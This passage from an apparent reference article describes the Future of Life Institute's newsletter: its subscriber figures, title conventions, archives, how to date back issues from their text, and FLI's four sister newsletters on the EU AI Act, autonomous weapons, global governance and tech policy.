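The number had not changed for four issues before the pause letter, then rose by about 5,000 in five months. The letter's publicity is the obvious explanation, though FLI didn't give one. A much larger jump, of about 11,000, came between the July and September issues of 2023, four months after the letter but right after the move to beehiiv. FLI may have merged mailing lists or started to count differently when it changed services. A sudden rush of new readers is also possible, but growth slowed again almost at once. The Future of Life Institute's *The Year of Fake* (2024) still listed the count as 41,000+ in January 2024.

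The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now gives two different subscriber figures on its newsletter page. It describes what "our 40,000+ subscribers can expect", and further down invites visitors to join "70,000+ others". The lower figure looks out of date, because FLI's March 2025 issue gave 44,000+. The higher one is recent, since the same invitation still said 40,000+ in December 2025, but it refers to people who receive "periodic updates on our work and focus areas", which may include people on FLI's other mailing lists. The March 2025 figure, the last given in an issue, is therefore safer to quote for the monthly newsletter than either number on the page, though it is FLI's own count and includes subscribers who never open the email.

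The stated reading times may be an imprecise guide to length. They rose from six minutes in June 2023 to ten in July, although the July text is only about a tenth longer. FLI may have started counting the videos or simply changed its method of estimating. By March 2025 its estimate was 12 minutes, which is fairly long for an email that had been a quick read in early 2023.

### Headlines only

The newsletter's titles had included a headline since September 2022. In March 2023, FLI dropped the month from the titles, and for the next two years every title began with "Future of Life Institute Newsletter", followed by the main story. The last issue titled this way was *Recommendations for the AI Action Plan*, posted on 31 March 2025.

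The next issue, posted on 1 May, is titled "Where are the safety teams?", without the old prefix. Subscribers would already have seen the sender's name in their inbox, so the prefix mostly took up space that the headline could use. But the title no longer identifies the issue as a newsletter or gives its month, which makes it harder to find later.

The Future of Life Institute lists ten issues posted between March and December 2025, and all ten have headlines about AI. Two of the four issues from September 2022 to February 2023 had led with nuclear weapons. The 2025 titles trace one political fight through the year, from "One Big Beautiful Bill…banning state AI laws?!" in May to "Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation" in July and "Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws… Again…" in December.

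The Future of Life Institute was still publishing the newsletter monthly in late 2026, and by 5 December its beehiiv front page had an issue newer than November's.

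## Finding back issues, and FLI's other newsletters

FLI's main website has web copies of back issues from every year since 2014, and the beehiiv archive has the issues since August 2023. The website's filters cover subject and type of content but not dates, so finding the issue for a particular month usually means scrolling to the right part of a list and then reading the text. The posting date alone isn't reliable because it is sometimes months away from the day FLI sent the email.

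### Where to look

The best place to start is the Future of Life Institute's newsletter page, which lists the ten latest issues with their titles, posting dates and a line on the contents. A "Load more" button brings up older ones. The line on the contents helps in finding issues since March 2023, whose titles don't include the month. For example, a reader can follow SB 1047, the AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, through the list from "A look at SB 1047" in July to "A disappointing outcome for the AI safety bill" in October.

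The "Our content" part of the website has two plainer lists, with up to 20 entries on a page and no summaries. "Archives: Newsletters" has everything that FLI filed as a newsletter, including some by another organisation. "Category: Newsletters" leaves those out and lists each early issue only once, so it is the better list for 2014 to 2017. Neither is completely reliable. One version of the category list goes straight from 1 May to 5 March 2025, without the issue of 31 March. An issue missing from one list may be in the other, so a gap doesn't necessarily mean that FLI skipped a month.

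FLI's beehiiv archive is easier to use for issues since August 2023. It runs to four pages, with an "Older Editions" link at the top for anything earlier. Its dates are probably closer to the day of sending, because FLI sends the emails from beehiiv. *Hollywood Talks AI*, for example, is dated a day later on the main website.

Readers who know an issue's byline can find it faster through the author's page. The first 20 entries on the Future of Life Institute's page for Kumar are all newsletters, from November 2018 to June 2020. Munro's author page on the institute's beehiiv site also has a line on the contents of each issue. This method works badly for periods when the byline kept changing.

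### An example: April 2023

Suppose a researcher wants the issue for April 2023.

1. The beehiiv archive starts in August 2023, so the issue must be on the main website.
2. In the list, the posting dates for that spring are 1 March, 31 March and 31 May. None is in April, and no title mentions April.
3. Two issues have the date 31 March: *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* and *Don't Look Up!* One version of the Future of Life Institute's full list has only the former, with 19 entries on the page instead of 20. A reader who sees that version has to search the site for the other title.
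4. The text of the two issues shows which is which.

*Don't Look Up!* is the April issue. In it, Jones quoted the G7 foreign ministers' communiqué of 18 April and mentioned Tegmark's 25 April article in Time. FLI aims to send the newsletter at the end of each month, so the real date is probably in the last days of April. Whoever posted the web copy may have copied the March page and not changed the date.

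Two smaller clues support the same order. *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* has a lower subscriber count than *Don't Look Up!*, which has the same count as Jones's May issue. Akhil also mentioned that "last months newsletter" had covered the conference in Costa Rica, the lead story in February, so *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* has to be the March issue.

### Dating an issue from its text

The same method works for other issues. The text must have been written after the latest event it describes as over and before the first deadline or event it describes as still to come. Galef's January 2015 issue reports Musk's donation, which FLI announced on 15 January, and describes grant applications as opening on "Thursday, January 22". Galef must therefore have written it between about 15 and 22 January, although the web copies are dated 31 January and 1 February.

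Galef's April 2015 issue is a clearer case, because both copies report a meeting on 4 April but carry earlier dates. The 17 May deadline for full proposals was still to come, so the text was written between the meeting and that deadline. FLI could have sent the email on 1 April and added the meeting to the web copies later, but a wrong date is the simpler explanation.

| Issue | Date on web copy | Better evidence |
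|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | 31 January and 1 February 2015 | Written between 15 and 22 January |
| April 2015 | 1 and 2 April 2015 | Written after 4 April and before 17 May |
| July, August and September 2016 | All 14 October 2016 | Months in the titles |
| June 2018 | 10 August 2018 | Month in the title; the July issue is dated 4 August |
| February to June 2020 | All 15 July 2020 | Months in the titles |
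| October and November 2021 | Both 10 December 2021 | Months in the titles |
| April 2023 | 31 March 2023 | Written on or after 25 April |

Most of the errors in the table are late dates, which come from FLI posting several issues at once. Someone looking for a single issue can go by the month in its title, but the late dates could mislead anyone measuring how often the newsletter came out. Judging by posting dates alone, FLI appears to have sent nothing between 12 February and 15 July 2020 and then five newsletters in one day, but the real breaks in publication came later.

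A web address can contain the same mistake, as in an older address for the Future of Life Institute's *FLI February 2020 Newsletter* (2020), which includes the July posting date and so isn't independent confirmation. The order of entries that share a date is also unreliable, since the three issues dated 14 October 2016 run from September back to July in the institute's full list but from July to September in its category list.

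Issue titles no longer include the month, and the most common mistake since then has been to rely on the posting date. An issue sent on the first of the month is mostly about the month before. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *What does global governance of AI look like?*, posted on 1 July 2026, is in effect the June issue, and its main stories include an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. Citations to recent issues are clearest with the title and full date, since "the July newsletter" could mean either of two issues.

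### Duplicates and MIRI's newsletters

Some of the early issues are on the website twice. The copies of the November 2014, January 2015 and April 2015 issues are dated a day apart. The two copies of the November 2015 issue have the same date, as do the two copies of that year's review. The one-day differences could come from a change of time zone when FLI moved its pages to a new system, but FLI hasn't explained them. Both copies of Galef's November 2014 issue have the same text.

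The full list also includes newsletters by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that does research on AI safety. *MIRI November Newsletter* (Bensinger, 2015) is typical. FLI added two sentences at the top, introducing MIRI as "one of our partner organizations". The rest is Bensinger's list of MIRI's papers, audiobooks and news links, with a MIRI signature and postal address at the end. *MIRI August 2016 Newsletter* (Future of Life Institute, 2016) ends with a link to the original on MIRI's website. All the MIRI entries from 2015 to April 2017 have "MIRI" in their titles, so people can spot them easily, but a program that counts entries will include them.

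Counting every entry in the Future of Life Institute's full list can greatly overstate the number of FLI issues. The part from February 2015 to May 2016 has 20 entries. Nine are MIRI's and four are second copies, if the untitled entries of 15 and 16 August 2015 are both the summer issue. The other seven are FLI issues. The numbers beside the website's filters can't replace a hand count, because one version of the category page shows 152 items of the type "Newsletters" and another shows 35.

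The website also adds new material to old pages. Below the text of each issue are a sign-up box and the headlines of recent newsletters, so a copy of the November 2014 issue has a headline from October 2026 at the bottom. A search for a recent subject can therefore bring up an issue that is ten years too old. On one copy of the April 2015 issue, Galef's text is followed by two sign-up boxes, one showing 20,000+ subscribers and the other 70,000+, but neither number is from 2015. The best figure for the main newsletter is now 60,000+, from the issue of 1 July 2026, up from 44,000+ in March 2025.

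### The four sister newsletters

FLI's newsletter page lists four issue-specific newsletters. Each has its own archive, so its issues are unlikely to be in the main newsletter's archive. Three are on Substack, and the Autonomous Weapons Newsletter is on beehiiv.

| Newsletter | Written by | First issue | Stated schedule | Archive | Latest issue with a known date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The EU AI Act Newsletter | Risto Uuk | Probably March or April 2022 | Every two weeks | Substack, under "artificialintelligenceact" | No. 103, May or June 2026 |
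| The Autonomous Weapons Newsletter | Anna Hehir and Maggie Munro | Planned for mid-March 2024 | Monthly | beehiiv, at its own domain, "autonomousweapons" with the ending "news" | 2 April 2026 |
| AI Global Governance Insights | Imane Bello | Probably 2025 or earlier | Monthly | Substack, under "aiglobalgovernance" | None |
| Not Another Big Tech Stack | Mark Brakel | Probably summer 2024 | Monthly | Substack, under "notanotherbigtech" | About September 2024 |

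The EU AI Act Newsletter is the most regular of the four. Its issues are numbered, which makes its archive much easier to use than the main one. Uuk published number 92 on 15 December 2025, two weeks after number 91. The first issue is harder to date. Number 33 (Future of Life Institute) opens with Spain taking over the presidency of the EU Council, which happened on 1 July 2023. Counting back at about one issue every two weeks puts the first issue in the spring of 2022. *The AI Act* (Uuk, 2021), a page dated 27 August 2021, has an invitation to subscribe, but the invitation must be more recent than that date because it gives a figure of more than 40,000 subscribers.

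That invitation calls the newsletter the "go-to resource for EU policymakers" on the Act. Tech Policy Press' undated profile *Risto Uuk* identifies Uuk as FLI's Head of EU Policy and Research and puts the readership at more than 45,000. If these figures are right, a newsletter about a single law has about as many subscribers as FLI's main newsletter had in early 2025. The newsletter also has an audio version. Uuk's issue of 27 May 2025 runs nine minutes, with about three on the legislative process and more than four on outside analyses.

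The main newsletter covers the same law far more briefly. In February 2024, it reported in two sentences that all 27 EU countries had endorsed the Act. Uuk's newsletter covers negotiation and enforcement in detail. Number 33 describes a document setting out Spain's positions on the definition of AI, the list of high-risk uses and the assessment of effects on fundamental rights. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* gives 23 June 2026 as the deadline for comments on draft guidelines for classifying high-risk systems. That kind of detail is useful to people who have to comply with the Act or want to influence how officials apply it, but probably not to most readers of the main newsletter.

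FLI announced the Autonomous Weapons Newsletter in February 2024 as an "objective resource" for policymakers, journalists and diplomats. The main newsletter still covered the subject, and led with it that spring in *Building Momentum on Autonomous Weapons*. The Autonomous Weapons Newsletter began in March 2024 as a monthly but soon fell behind schedule. Its 11th edition came out on 27 May 2025, when the 15th was due. Munro and Hehir (2026) resumed it on 2 April with *Welcome back to The Autonomous Weapons Newsletter!*, after a ten-month break that they didn't explain. FLI was still advertising it as monthly in November 2026, but that isn't good evidence that new issues were coming out.

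The two newsletters differ most clearly in their coverage of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In March 2023, the main newsletter reported in a single sentence that a session had ended on 10 March. In April 2026, Munro and Hehir reported on a session held from 2 to 6 March, where more than 70 states supported starting negotiations based on a draft text. They counted 130 states in favour of a treaty in principle and linked to an analysis of each day's discussions.

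Most of that issue is about a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War, and the use of AI in the war in Iran. Munro and Hehir explained how outsiders might tell that an army is using AI, for example from the number of strikes or from drones that keep navigating without a data link or GPS, but warned that only the army can confirm it. Under "Our Take" they argued that governments, not a private company, should decide which military uses are acceptable. They clearly labelled this as opinion, but the newsletter is less neutral than promised in the announcement.

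Imane Bello, a former lawyer who leads FLI's work on the international AI summits, writes AI Global Governance Insights. Uuk's list of recommended newsletters describes it in English and French, which suggests that Bello also hopes to reach French-speaking officials. FLI doesn't give a start date. Reletter's *AI Global Governance Insights*, an undated directory entry, counts ten issues. If the newsletter was monthly and the count is from mid-2026, the first issue would have appeared in the autumn of 2025, or earlier if Bello skipped some months. The newsletter was evidently still part of FLI's plans in July 2026, when FLI featured it on a redesigned web page about global governance.

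It fills a gap in the main newsletter, whose policy coverage is often about the United States. The issue that announced the redesigned page has stories on American export controls, Trump's executive order, a letter from state legislators and a lawsuit by Florida. Apart from FLI's own projects, the issue's main item on international institutions is a UN report on children in armed conflict.

Not Another Big Tech Stack is more personal. Mark Brakel, FLI's policy director and a former Dutch diplomat, sent the first edition to people he had already been in touch with and invited them to disagree with him. Reletter's directory entry for the newsletter lists three issues, about a month apart. The latest begins with Ivanka Trump sharing an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. She shared it in September 2024, so Brakel probably started the newsletter that summer. The entry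 seems to date from only two months after the third issue, so there may well be later ones.

Brakel describes his Substack newsletter, *Not Another Big Tech Stack*, as "unaffiliated with any of the major AI companies". It isn't independent of FLI, though, and the second edition opens with FLI's job openings before turning to military AI. Brakel gives his own view of the policy debate, while the main newsletter's policy section lists what governments have done.
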